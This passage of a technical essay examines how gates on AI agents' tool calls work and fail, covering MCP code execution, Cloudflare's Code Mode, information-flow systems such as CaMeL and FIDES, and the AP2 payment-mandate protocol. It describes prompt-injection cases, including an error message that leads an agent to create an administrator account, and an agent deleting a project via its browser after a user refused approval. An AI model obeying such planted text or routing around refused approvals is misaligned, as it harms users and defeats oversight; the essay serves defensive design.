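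However, the number of engines now grows with the number of services. Each engine needs rules and produces its own log of decisions, and Schwartz acknowledges that people will need better tools to use so many logs. When the company changes its payment limit, it must make sure every engine receives the new rule. The company can add engines only to services it runs, so it depends on other owners to add them to the rest.

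A company can use both arrangements. InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* recommends several layers of control, with enforcement both at the gateway and beyond it. Schneider's theory supports this, because monitors that run together enforce all of their policies, so adding one never weakens another. The gateway can refuse unapproved tools, including those on servers without their own engine, and the payment service can enforce its limit on requests that the gateway never receives.

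## Browsers, shells and code execution

A short list of tools can be harder to gate than a long one. Suppose a company gives its agent only three tools: `browser_click`, `run_command` and `execute_code`. Someone can review all three in half an hour, but the agent could use any of them to look up a supplier's address or to empty the company's bank account. The gate holds up everything the agent does if all three are on the list of high-stakes tools, and stops nothing if none of them is.

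Tools like these are popular. In Stein's data, general-purpose tools make up 14.3% of published tools but 45.4% of downloads.

### Why developers shorten the tool list

The model's context usually has to hold the result of each call as well as the tool definitions. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* describes how tools that work well separately can interfere with one another, making an agent less effective when it has them all at once. In 2025 Microsoft's researchers launched servers from two catalogues and kept 1,470 for study. Most offered four tools or fewer, but GitHub's server offered 91 and the largest offered 256. OpenAI advised developers to give a model fewer than 20 tools at a time. According to Microsoft, a large set of tools could lower some models' performance by up to 85%. Newer models probably cope better, but developers still pay for the tokens that tool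 definitions and results take up.

Interference also affects gates. The researchers found 775 tools whose names clashed, including 32 named `search` and nine named `send_message`. If someone approves the `send_message` tool for the company's internal chat, a gate that checks only the name would also allow a different `send_message` tool that sends messages to customers. Claude Code avoids such clashes by adding a unique prefix to each name.

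Developers have two main ways to keep unneeded tool definitions and data out of the model's context. With tool search, the model looks for the tools it needs, and the host loads only their definitions. With code execution, the model writes a script that calls the tools, and a sandbox runs it. If an agent has to add up 400 unpaid invoices, direct calls pass every invoice through the model, whereas a script can fetch them in a loop and return only the total.

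An agent that finds `send_payment` through a tool search still calls it by name, so a rule about that name still works. But if a script makes the payment, the host may receive only a call to the tool that runs scripts.

An attacker who can influence an agent's tool search can influence which tools the agent uses. Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, tested a language model that picks tools for the agent and found that a malicious tool description could fully control its choice.

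### Direct calls and code execution compared

Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, compared direct tool calls with code execution on MCP-Bench, a public set of tasks that use real MCP servers. They chose 34 tasks and 10 of the benchmark's 28 servers. Twenty of the tasks need one server, ten need two and four need three. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini attempted every task both ways, and three judges based on GPT-4o scored the results.

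Code execution used fewer tokens and less time on average. It finished most tasks with a single script, while direct calls often took dozens of turns. Quality was similar overall, but scripts did worse on some three-server tasks. For example, a script might leave out a conditional step that an agent working call by call could have added later.

The study shows the savings in charts, without percentages, and the models it tested were already old in 2026. Rai's experiment gives exact figures for three newer models, each of which attempted 119 tasks in a simulated workplace with 42 tools.

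| Model | Success with direct calls | Success with code | Tokens per task with direct calls | Tokens per task with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 26,602 | 4,362 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 16,779 | 5,112 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 74,608 | 7,553 |

Gemma's gain in success is small enough that it could be due to chance. Rai fixed the analysis plan before the final tests, which makes the results more credible, but the 119 tasks came from only 21 templates. The scripts also depended on good documentation. Without notes on what each tool returns, Nemotron's success rate with code fell from 55.5% to 16.0%, well below its rate with direct calls.

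Code execution also creates security risks. Felendler and colleagues listed 16 classes of attack and tried four attacks on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Two worked with both methods, and two worked only with code execution. In one of the latter, a malicious database tool returned an error message with instructions to create an administrator account. The agent rewrote its script to handle the error. The new script created the account, gave it access to every door in the system, and then ran the user's query.

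The agent already had permission to use the tools that create accounts and open doors, so the script didn't need to break out of its sandbox. Felendler and colleagues therefore conclude that a sandbox alone isn't enough. They added other defences, including language models that check tool descriptions and results for planted instructions. These defences blocked all four attacks, but the team didn't test them against attackers who know about them.

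The study's claim that the error-message attack is exclusive to code execution seems too strong. MCP's designers recommend showing errors to the model, so an instruction planted in an error could also influence an agent's next direct call. The two methods differ more clearly in how a gate can stop an action. A host can hold back a direct call to `grant_door_access` by name, but if a script makes the call, a gate has to intercept it as it leaves the sandbox.

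Scripts can also do damage without an attacker. MCP has a flag for failed calls, but servers in Microsoft's tests often reported an error in the text of the result and left the flag off. GPT-4.1 classified 3,536 of 5,983 unflagged results as errors. Many servers needed credentials that the researchers lacked, so errors are probably less common in normal use. A model that reads "backup failed" can stop, but a script that checks only the flag might go on to delete the original files.

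### Cloudflare's Code Mode server

Cloudflare, which delivers and protects website traffic, has a programming interface with over 2,500 endpoints. An endpoint is an address that accepts particular kinds of request, such as changing a firewall rule or publishing a program. Glama's *Cloudflare MCP Server* reproduces Cloudflare's own comparison of ways to offer these endpoints to an agent. As 2,594 separate tools with full schemas, they would take up 1,170,523 tokens, or about 450 each. Roughly 440 of these tools would fill a 200,000-token context window.

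Carey, in *Code Mode*, describes the server that Cloudflare built instead. Two tools, `search` and `execute`, cover the whole interface in about 1,000 tokens. Each takes a script as its main argument. The agent uses `search` to find the endpoints it needs in the interface's documentation, and `execute` to send requests to them. For example, this script lists a customer's Workers, which are programs that run on Cloudflare's network:

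```javascript
async () => cloudflare.request({
  method: "GET",
  path: `/accounts/${accountId}/workers/scripts`
})
```

This one deletes the Worker that runs an online shop's checkout:

```javascript
async () => cloudflare.request({
  method: "DELETE",
  path: `/accounts/${accountId}/workers/scripts/checkout`
})
```

In both cases the agent calls `execute` with text, so a gate that checks only the tool's name and schema can't distinguish them. The headers in the July 2026 version of MCP don't help, because they contain the same tool name for both.

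The server can also gain new capabilities without any change to its tools. When Cloudflare adds a product, agents can use it through `execute` immediately. A host that pinned the tool's definition would find the same fingerprint, and a count of public tools wouldn't rise.

Customers can turn Code Mode off. The server then offers a separate tool for each endpoint, with names such as `post_d1_database`, so a gate can again check calls by tool name. The tool definitions take up about 244,000 tokens if the host loads them all into the context. A host that runs scripts itself can avoid loading them all and still check each named call that a script makes.

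### What a label on `execute` could mean

Under MCP's definitions, the accurate labels for `execute` are `readOnlyHint` false and `destructiveHint` true, since a script can delete things. Those are also the default values, so the labels add no information. VS Code asks the user before running any tool not labeled read-only, according to the MCP Blog (2026). The user would therefore have to approve `execute` whether the script lists the Workers or deletes one.

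Labeling a code-execution tool as non-destructive would be false for some scripts. Scalekit, a company that connects agents to other services, lists four tools on Cloudflare's server. It marks `execute` as "write" and none of the four as destructive, even though `execute` can delete resources, according to its description. Scalekit doesn't state who chose these labels. A host that relied on them and asked for approval only before running destructive tools would let the agent delete the checkout without asking.

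A gateway can also refuse `execute` altogether, which SecureAuth gives as its example of a read-only policy. This blocks every change, but it also blocks the agent from reading the customer's account, because reads go through `execute` too. The agent can still search the documentation.

The proposed preflight check would let the server label each script separately. This would be easy for the two scripts above, but harder for a script that deletes every Worker that had no visitors last month, because whether it deletes anything depends on data it hasn't fetched yet. Computer scientists have proved that no method can predict such behaviour correctly for every possible script. No prediction is needed if the gate acts only when the script sends a DELETE request.

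### What a gate can still check

A script in Cloudflare's sandbox can't contact the API directly. It passes each request to a function outside the sandbox, which adds the customer's credential and sends the request on. Cloudflare's *Build a search and execute MCP server* explains how other companies can offer their own APIs this way. The function receives each request's method, path and body, so a developer can put a gate in it. A rule such as "allow GET requests and ask about the rest" could cover thousands of endpoints, including ones added later.

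This rule misclassifies some requests. Cloudflare's interface uses POST requests for analytics queries, which only read data, so the gate would require unnecessary approval for them. A GET request can also be high-stakes if it retrieves private data. The developer can correct both kinds of error with rules for particular paths.

The function that creates the server in Cloudflare's guide, `openApiMcpServer()`, has no built-in way to hold an individual request until a person approves it, so the developer has to write one. The same software package also includes a runtime that does have this feature. In Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works*, the software intercepts every call that a script makes to an outside service:

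1. When the script reaches a method that needs approval, the software records the method and its arguments and stops the script.
2. The application can show the method and arguments to the user.
3. If the user approves, the software runs the script again from the beginning. It supplies stored results for calls that have already taken effect, so that nothing happens twice.
4. It makes the approved call, and the script continues.

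If the second run reaches a different method or different arguments at that point, the software stops the run with an error, so the approval applies only to the call the user saw.

Since July 2026, an agent's search results have also shown which methods need approval, according to Cloudflare's *Agents SDK reduces MCP schema conversion* (2026). The label now applies to a specific method instead of to `execute`, and the software stops the script whatever the agent does with the label. But the developer still has to decide which methods need approval, and a dangerous method that nobody marks will run without approval. Marking thousands of methods one by one could create the same backlog as a list of tools.

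The software can also try to undo a script's calls, starting with the most recent. It skips methods for which the developer hasn't written an undo function. If it undoes at least one call, it records the whole script as "rolled back", so a script that made ten changes could have that status with nine still in place. Rejecting a call doesn't undo the script's earlier calls. Cloudflare describes Code Mode as experimental and advises caution in production.

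Only the operator of the sandbox can set these gates. Cloudflare runs the sandbox in the server for its own interface, so a customer can't add a rule about DELETE requests there. However, the customer can limit the agent's credential. The user chooses which permissions to grant when connecting, and a script with only read permission can't delete a Worker. If a script needs a missing permission, the server prompts the host to request it. The limit then holds only if the user refuses, and people approve most requests.

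A gate can also restrict network destinations. Cloudflare's sandbox blocks direct connections by default, which makes it hard for a script to send a customer's data to an attacker's server. Restricting destinations is less precise for a shell that needs the internet. Web traffic is usually encrypted, so a simple network filter can identify which site a program contacts but not what the program does there. If the filter allows GitHub so that the agent can download code, the agent may also be able to publish the company's code.

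Finally, a host can limit what an agent can change. Cloudflare's sandbox, for example, has no file system. An agent with a shell usually needs files, but the host can give it a copy of a project folder and ask the user to review the changes before applying them to the original. The review can reveal a harmful edit no matter which command made it, but it doesn't work for emails or payments, which take effect as soon as the agent sends them.

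### Why web pages are harder to check

Documented interfaces are designed for programs, and web pages are designed for people. The table compares what a gate typically has to work with.

| | Scripts using a documented interface | Shell | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | The method, path and body of each request | The command, which may start a program that does something else | A click or keystroke, and the requests that the page sends |
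| Permissions | A credential with chosen permissions | Any password or key in files the shell can read | Usually everything the logged-in user can do |
| Destinations | One service | Any address that the sandbox allows | Any site that the browser allows |
| State at risk | Whatever the credential covers | Files in the sandbox, and any service the shell can log in to | Anything the user can change on the site |

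Suppose the agent pays Northgate's €1,840 invoice on the bank's website. It fills in a form, clicks "Continue" and then clicks "Confirm". The last tool call may contain only the button's position on the screen. The gate has to interpret the page to determine that the click sends €1,840 to Northgate, and this may fail when the bank redesigns the site.

The gate could instead inspect the request that the page sends to the bank, but a rule about the amount wouldn't be dependable. Only the bank's own page and servers need to understand the request's format, so the bank doesn't have to document it and can change it without notice.

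A browser can also give an agent a way around gates on other tools. Microsoft's researchers describe adding GitHub's MCP server to Magentic-One, a system of agents that already has a browser and a command line. The agents can then use GitHub through the server, the browser or the command line, and permission to use one doesn't imply permission to use the others. Suppose a company requires approval for deletions through the MCP server, and the user refuses to let an agent delete a project. The agent could still delete it in the browser if the user has logged in there. A gate on the server's tools doesn't provide complete mediation unless the company closes the other routes.

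### Checking requests instead of tool names

The same general-purpose tool can be safe or dangerous depending on how it is used, so there is no point in classifying it by name. When an agent works through a documented interface, the gate can instead check each request, which is more informative than most tool names. For example, a DELETE request with a path identifies what the agent is about to remove, which a tool name like `tidy_records` does not.

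In the earlier formula, this can raise *r*, the share of high-stakes actions that the system recognises. A sandbox with only one way out can also raise *c*, the share of those that reach the gate. Both are usually lower for a shell, which can run programs the gate can't interpret and may have several routes to the same service. A browser makes *r* especially uncertain, because the gate has to infer what each click does.

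Tool names are still useful for deciding whether an agent should have a shell or a browser at all. A rule that removes the browser is easy to write, and it prevents more actions than blocking hundreds of narrow tools would.

A company can also choose which route an agent uses for its most dangerous actions. It could let the agent make payments only through the bank's documented interface, block the bank's website in the agent's browser, and keep the bank password out of the agent's shell. Some services have no public interface, so the company has to either accept a weaker gate in the browser or have a person do the task.

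## Harm from combinations and sequences of permitted calls

A gate can apply its rules correctly to every call and still let an agent do harm, because some harm comes only from several calls together. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent that books a trip on a budget of €1,500. To save time, it books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. A gate that checks each call separately allows both because each price is within the budget, but the total is €1,600. The agent's software then abandons the trip and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the user loses €900.

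### Limits on totals

The gate could have caught the overspend by keeping a running total. Let *C* be what the agent has spent, *R* what it has reserved for calls that haven't finished, *a* the new amount and *B* the budget. The gate allows the call if

*C* + *R* + *a* ≤ *B*

When the agent requests the flight, *C* and *R* are both zero, so the gate allows it and adds €900 to *R*. The hotel would bring the total to €1,600, so the gate refuses it. A gate that counted only completed payments would have allowed both bookings, because neither payment was complete when the gate checked. The gate moves a call's amount from *R* to *C* if the call succeeds and releases the reservation if it fails. If the connection drops before the outcome is known, the amount has to stay in *R*.

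Many small transfers need the same kind of rule. A limit of €500 per payment permits twenty payments of €490, or €9,800 in total. A daily limit of €2,000 would stop the fifth payment. A limit on a total is a safety property in Schneider's sense, so a gate can enforce it if the host or gateway records the earlier payments.

The limit also has to cover all the calls that spend from the same account. If three payment tools each have their own daily limit of €2,000, the agent can spend €6,000 a day, and connecting a fourth raises that to €8,000. A limit on the account stays the same however many tools can spend from it.

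### Three conditions for data theft

Payments add up to a single number, but a leak of private data doesn't. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

1. The agent can access private data.
2. It reads untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control.
3. It can send information to the outside.

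Language models can't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from instructions in a web page or an email, so an attacker can use such text to make an agent steal data. The theft fails unless the agent has access to data worth stealing, the attacker can get instructions to the agent, and the agent can send the data to the attacker.

Each condition is ordinary on its own, and an email account can meet all three. GitHub's MCP server could also meet all three, since it let an agent read public comments from strangers, read private code and publish changes. When researchers reported such problems in a finished product, the vendor usually blocked the route by which data could leave. Willison points out that no vendor can do this for users who combine tools from several sources, as MCP encourages.

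The March 2026 Model Context Protocol blog post concludes that risk depends on the whole session, meaning one run of an agent with all its tools and everything it has read. The risk of an email search tool, for example, depends on the session's other tools. Labels that describe each tool in isolation therefore can't establish whether it is safe.

Willison also distrusts products that claim to detect 95% of attacks. If a filter has an independent 95% chance of stopping each attempt, an attacker has a better than even chance of getting through within 14 attempts.

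### Labels instead of combinations

Reviewing every combination of tools by hand quickly becomes impossible as the number of tools grows, because *n* tools form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples.

| Tools | Pairs | Triples | Yes-or-no labels, at three per tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 30 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 | 150 |
| 200 | 19,900 | 1,313,400 | 600 |

Reviewing every combination of three tools from a set of 50, at ten minutes each, would take one person more than a year and a half of full-time work. This estimate doesn't include reviewing the same three tools in different orders.

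However, a company doesn't have to review combinations of tools if the harm depends on a few properties. It can record whether each tool reads private data, exposes the agent to untrusted content, or sends information out. For a fifty-first tool, the company then adds three labels instead of reviewing 1,225 new triples. During a session, the gate tracks which properties have occurred. Three yes-or-no properties give 2³ = 8 possible states, and the gate forbids only the one in which all three are true. Several draft proposals for MCP would add labels of this kind.

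*MCP Colors* (Willison, 2025) describes Tim Kellogg's version, which has only two labels. Red tools expose the agent to untrusted instructions, blue tools take critical actions, and an agent should never mix the two. This scheme also covers payments and deletions, which can do harm without leaking anything. Kellogg labelled about 200 tools in a spreadsheet with a language model's help.

Suppose a user asks an agent to check what the company owes Northgate, look up the supplier's new delivery terms online, and email a summary to a colleague.

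| Call | Property | Session state afterwards | Gate's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the unpaid invoices | Private data | Private | Allow |
| Read the supplier's web page | Untrusted content | Private and untrusted | Allow |
| Email the colleague | Sends out | All three, if allowed | Block, or ask the user |

The gate blocks the email because the page might have influenced it, and does not check whether the page contains planted instructions. Under this scheme, an agent can still read freely with selective gating, but the host has to record every read, because a read that is harmless on its own can make a later call dangerous.

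The order of the calls also matters. If the agent sends an email before it reads the page, the page can't influence that email. A gate that forbids the eighth state would then unnecessarily stop the agent from reading the page. A more precise gate blocks only sending, and only once the session contains both private data and untrusted content. It tracks only those two properties, so it has four states instead of eight.

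One wrong label can make either version fail. If nobody labels the web tool as a source of untrusted content, the gate still treats the session as only private and allows the email. With 50 tools, that one error affects all 1,176 triples that include the web tool. If each label is right 90% of the time, independently, and each property enters the session through only one tool, the gate recognises about 73% of dangerous sessions. An outside server can also deliberately supply false labels, as it can with MCP's existing ones.

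Correct labels create a different problem by restricting ordinary tasks. The web tool should also have the "sends out" label, because web requests can leak data. The more precise rule would then let the agent read one web page after the invoices, but not a second. An inbox contains both private data and messages from strangers, so an agent that opened it couldn't reply to anyone without approval.

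In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) measured how much this kind of over-blocking reduces task completion. On AgentDojo, they gave an agent's whole conversation a single label that became stricter as the agent read more, and they blocked calls that broke their policies. With the policies in place, the agent's success rate fell from 98.8% to 37.5% on banking tasks and from 93.3% to 20.0% on Slack tasks.

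### Tracking data with CaMeL and FIDES

A session label is crude because once the agent reads a single web page, the label restricts everything it does afterwards, including work unrelated to the page. Data-flow tracking instead labels each piece of data and follows it from call to call.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, released in 2025, works this way. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send Bob a reminder about a meeting:

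1. A planning model that sees only the user's request writes a short program, which fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
2. Special software runs the program. To extract the address, it calls a second model, which reads the email but has no tools.
3. The software records that the address came from the email and is therefore untrusted.
4. Before sending the reminder, it checks the recipient against a policy. If the address isn't a known one, it can ask the user.

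Text in the email can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads the email. The text could still cause the second model to return the wrong address, so the check on the recipient is necessary. Willison's earlier design had the two models but not this check.

FIDES, from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, gives each piece of data an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label, which can list the people who may read it. Combined data carries the restrictions of all its sources. If Ana, Ben and Cleo may read one document, and Ben, Cleo and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cleo may read a summary of both. The summary is untrusted if either document is. One policy allows a consequential call only if it is based on trusted data, and another allows data to be sent only to people who may read it.

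To avoid restricting the whole conversation, FIDES stores untrusted results in variables that the planning model can pass to other tools without reading them. When the plan depends on what a variable contains, such as whether any email asks for a meeting, an isolated model can read it and answer yes or no, which is too little information to carry an instruction.

The table shows the percentage of AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed with GPT-4o when nobody was attacking it.

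| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| One label for the conversation, with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The undefended agent carried out 152 attacks, while the two agents with policies carried out none. FIDES also completed more tasks than the single-label agent in every area except travel, where many tools are permitted after untrusted reads. The stronger model o1 handled variables better, so FIDES probably reduces task completion less with current models.

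The security result depends on accurate labels, which were unusually easy to get in the AgentDojo benchmark. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so their labels covered every attack. A company doesn't know in advance which fields attacks will use.

The guarantee also covers only explicit flows, in which data passes directly into a call. It doesn't cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. For example, if an agent books a clinic appointment only when a test is positive, the booking reveals the result. Preventing such inferences would require blocking nearly every outward call after the agent had read anything private.

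Many of the banking tasks that FIDES blocked require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, much as a payment agent does with an invoice. Northgate wrote its own invoice, so the payee and amount on it are untrusted, and a strict policy would block the payment. The paying company could have a person confirm the payment, or compare the invoice with a trusted record such as a purchase order.

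CaMeL also fails many tasks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), a response from the company SentinelAI, cites a completion rate of 67% on AgentDojo. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 49 of 97 tasks, or 51%, in a later test with Claude Haiku 4.5. The two figures may reflect different models and policies, so they don't show that CaMeL has become less effective.

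The CaMeL paper acknowledges that somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and that users tire of approving actions. Because each tool has its own policy function, Tallam and Miller expect organisations with hundreds of interfaces to accumulate duplicated and inconsistent rules. They propose a form of selective gating, with full checks only for actions that are irreversible or visible to outsiders, but they don't test it on CaMeL.

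Newer systems try to reduce over-blocking by estimating which data actually influenced a call. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a 2026 survey of evidence tracing in agents, stresses that influence can make a call unsafe even if the call's content looks harmless. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares two systems, FIDES and NeuroTaint. In 140 cases where untrusted data did not influence the later call, FIDES wrongly flagged 94 and NeuroTaint one. In 40 cases of indirect influence on the agent's choices, FIDES missed 23 and NeuroTaint three. The comparison may favor NeuroTaint, because the researchers built it and because FIDES doesn't guarantee that it will catch indirect influence.

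*Sightline* (2026) also removes labels that a call picked up from data that didn't influence it. Under a FIDES-style policy, it let through none of 34 attack calls, but with so few cases the true miss rate could still be as high as about 8%. Costa and colleagues warn that relying on probabilistic estimates can weaken the guarantee that is data-flow tracking's main advantage over a classifier.

### Rules about the order of calls

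Some rules concern the order of calls, whatever data they carry. Nikolaou and colleagues consider an agent that helps a security team respond to break-ins. It must get a person's approval before it disconnects a computer from the network, and it must close or pass on every incident ticket it opens. CaMeL's policies judge each call as it happens, so they don't naturally express such rules. *CaMeLoT* checks the planning model's whole program before any tool runs:

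1. Software converts the program into a map of its possible states and the paths between them.
2. A model checker, a program that examines every path, tests each rule. For example, on every path, a request for approval must come before the call that disconnects a computer.
3. If some path breaks a rule, the model checker returns that path, and the planning model uses it to rewrite the program.

Schneider's monitors can't enforce the rule about tickets, for the same reason they can't enforce a rule that refunds must eventually be paid. *CaMeLoT* can check the ticket rule because the program already contains every later step.

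In a test with seven unsafe programs, *CaMeLoT* rejected all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. The team designed the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the test shows that the method works on such rules, but it doesn't measure how often agents break them. The approval rule checks only that the program requests approval. If the person refuses, the approval tool itself must stop the program, or the next call will disconnect the computer.

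Checking in advance can't enforce the trip's budget if the prices aren't known until the agent looks them up. It also needs a complete program, but many agents choose each call only after seeing the result of the last one.

### Eight ways for effects to go wrong

The flight in the trip example poses a problem that neither labels nor a running total can solve, because no later call can undo the booking. Trofimov and Novikov place it in a catalogue of eight anomalies, which are ways in which successful calls can leave the outside world in the wrong state. The anomalies fall into three groups:

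- **Uncertainty:** the agent's software doesn't know whether an effect happened.
- **Workflow:** an effect happens before the task as a whole is settled.
- **Interaction:** another agent or an outsider is involved.

| Group | Anomaly | Example | What the tool or its owner must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Duplicated effect | The agent pays one invoice twice | A way to recognise a repeated request |
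| Uncertainty | Missing effect | The agent closes an order whose payment never happened | A reliable report of the outcome, and a way to make several effects succeed or fail together |
| Uncertainty | Orphaned compensation | The agent issues a refund for a payment that may not have happened | A way to learn the outcome before refunding |
| Workflow | Surviving residue | An abandoned trip leaves a paid flight | A way to prevent or reverse the effect |
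| Workflow | Premature effect | A job offer goes out before its approval | A preview, or a provisional version of the effect |
| Workflow | Contaminated effect | Invitations name a room that the agent has since released | A record of which effects depend on which, and control over when they become final |
| Interaction | Conflicting effects | Two agents publish incompatible changes to one file | Coordination at the shared resource |
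| Interaction | Phantom compensation | The agent withdraws an offer after a supplier has acted on it | Control over who can see the effect, and when |

Software can make the same payment twice even if every call is within its limits. If the confirmation of the €1,840 payment to Northgate is lost and the software retries, Northgate receives €3,680 unless the server accepts an idempotency key.

Without a key or some way to look up the outcome, every option except waiting is risky, and waiting leaves the task unfinished. Paying again may duplicate the payment, and assuming success may leave the invoice unpaid. A refund may return money that was never paid. Abandoning the task may leave a completed payment in place. The November 2025 version of MCP added an experimental feature that gives the client an identifier for checking on a call. This helps, but the connection can fail before the identifier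 arrives.

To prevent surviving residue, the agent has to learn enough before it commits to anything. If both booking tools offered price quotes, the agent would see the total of €1,600 and look for a hotel under €600 before buying the flight. A provisional booking that expires automatically is even safer, because the price can't change in the meantime. Neither works for a negotiation, where the agent may have to make a real offer to learn how the other side will respond.

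Phantom compensation occurs when an agent successfully reverses an action but the action's consequences remain. Suppose an agent sends a supplier an offer and later withdraws it. The company's records return to their earlier state, but the supplier has already bought materials to fill the order. A gate that checks only whether a tool exists to withdraw the offer would classify sending it as reversible. The only reliable protection is to not send the offer until it is final.

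Trofimov and Novikov found that MCP's annotations can't fully express any of these capabilities. For example, a server can declare that a tool deals with outside systems, but it can't flag a conflict by declaring who else is changing the same file. A server could describe such features in its input schema or description, but hosts would have to learn each tool's arrangement separately. The six research systems they reviewed cover only parts of the catalogue, and these systems use information that their operators supply for particular tools.

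The catalogue is theoretical. It doesn't measure how often these failures happen, and it leaves formal proofs to future work. It also excludes attacks and false declarations, so a dishonest tool could cause further problems even if MCP had fields for everything in the table.

### Harm spread over several agents or accounts

A running total covers only the calls that pass through its gate. If a company has ten agents, each with its own daily limit of €2,000, together they can spend €20,000 a day. If three of them receive the same invoice, each may pay it once, and none of their gates detects a duplicate.

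Rules for individual agents can't prevent every conflict between them. Suppose an account holds €1,000, and two agents try to withdraw €600 and €700. Either withdrawal is possible alone, but whichever comes first makes the other impossible. Trofimov and Novikov argue that whether such effects can safely happen in any order has to be declared at the shared resource. If the effects can't, something has to control their order.

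Data labels can also get lost between agents. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database, another coordinated the work, and the third sent messages. The first two correctly treated text from the database as untrusted. But the coordinator included that text in its request to the third agent, which trusted the whole request as if it came from a user. Planted text could therefore change what the system did, even though every agent followed its own rules.

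Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and untrusted data separately, and keeps the labels attached to the data. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 0.0% of the time with multi-CaMeL, compared with 0.2% when each agent had its own protection and 12.9% with no protection. Individual protection therefore stopped nearly all the attacks in the benchmark, though it left a real gap. Agents completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, but the loss was modest with the strongest models.

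*Kaer* (2026) checks the combined plan of several agents working together. An agent reporting a failure must choose the cause from a fixed list, which prevents it from passing on planted instructions. The coordinator accepts a revised plan only if the plan satisfies the rules for the whole task and for each agent, unless the user explicitly authorises an exception.

Both systems rely on a coordinator that every agent works through. Agents that belong to different companies usually have no such coordinator, so a gate has to track their combined calls somewhere else. A bank can add up their payments if they all draw on one account. But if they use accounts at five banks, each bank sees only its own share, and none can check whether the total exceeds a limit.

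## Gates at the bank, the cloud provider or the device

Suppose an agent can call a hundred payment tools, each from a different author, that all draw on the same company bank account. A gate in the host has to recognise that each tool spends money. If its classifier misses 14% of such tools, as Yan's did, about 14 of them could make payments unchecked. The bank doesn't need to recognise the tools, because each one sends it an instruction to move money. A single rule at the bank, such as requiring a second approval for any payee the account has never paid, covers all hundred tools. It also covers new tools, scripts the agent writes for itself, and payments made on the bank's website.

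The argument for resource-side gates is that many tools act on few resources. For payments from a company's bank account, a gate at the bank brings both *r*, the share of high-stakes actions the system recognises, and *c*, the share that reach the gate, close to 1. Stein counted 1,578 servers that could execute payments by February 2026, but a company whose bank checks its payments doesn't have to keep track of them all. The bank's gate covers only that account, though. A tool that spends from a prepaid balance at a payment company uses a different resource with a different owner.

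An owner may also know about restrictions that the host doesn't. According to Biometric Update, Schwartz gave the example of data covered by agreements between organisations, which can limit access no matter who is asking. But a bank usually doesn't know what a payment is for. It can confirm that the company has paid Northgate before, but not that the company owes Northgate €1,840.

### Signed mandates for purchases

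The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, tries to supply some of that missing information. In April 2026, Google released version 0.2, which lets agents buy things while the user is away, and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops open standards.

AP2 is built on mandates, which are signed digital records of what a user has authorised. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the merchant verifies it. A payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay and to whom, and the companies that handle the payment verify it. An open mandate of either kind sets limits for a future purchase, while a closed one approves one particular purchase.

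Suppose an office manager asks an agent to buy printer paper from Northgate for at most €200, and then goes home. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase works like this:

1. **The user authorises limits.** The agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate. A "trusted surface", which is a screen that no language model controls, shows them to the manager for approval. The signed mandates include the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them.
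2. **The merchant fixes the order.** The agent fills a basket, and Northgate signs a record of the items and the total, which is €199.
3. **The agent presents closed mandates.** It signs them with its own key and sends them along with the open ones. Both closed mandates contain a fingerprint of Northgate's signed order, so nobody can attach them to a different order.
4. **The credential provider verifies the payment.** This is the company that holds the user's payment method, such as a digital wallet. It checks the signatures and the limits, and then gives the agent a credential for the purchase.
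5. **The merchant verifies the order.** Northgate checks that the order is the one it signed and that it meets the manager's conditions. Its payment processor checks that the credential belongs to this order and takes the payment.

If the manager stays at the screen, the process is simpler, because the manager sees the final order and approves the closed mandates directly.

The limits in the open payment mandate look like this, in the format of AP2's *Payment Mandate*:

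```json
"constraints": [
  {
    "type": "payment.amount_range",
    "currency": "EUR",
    "max": 20000
  },
  {
    "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
    "allowed": [
      { "id": "northgate", "name": "Northgate Paper Ltd" }
    ]
  }
]
```

The amounts are in cents, so the verifier checks that 19,900 is at most 20,000 and that Northgate is on the list. AP2 requires that deterministic code do these checks, even at a company that uses a language model to talk to the agent. Selective gating calls for narrow, formal checks like these, which work the same way whichever tool the agent used to shop. Other constraints let the agent buy repeatedly, for example once a month within a total budget, so the verifier has to keep a record of earlier purchases.

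The specification still has some problems. It defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives 100.50. A developer who copied the example might set a limit a hundred times too low, or build a verifier that reads other people's limits as a hundred times higher than they are. The specification also forbids an agent to present a second open mandate until it receives a rejection of the first, to prevent the agent from using one approval for several orders. An agent under an attacker's control could ignore that rule, so the verifiers have to detect reuse themselves.

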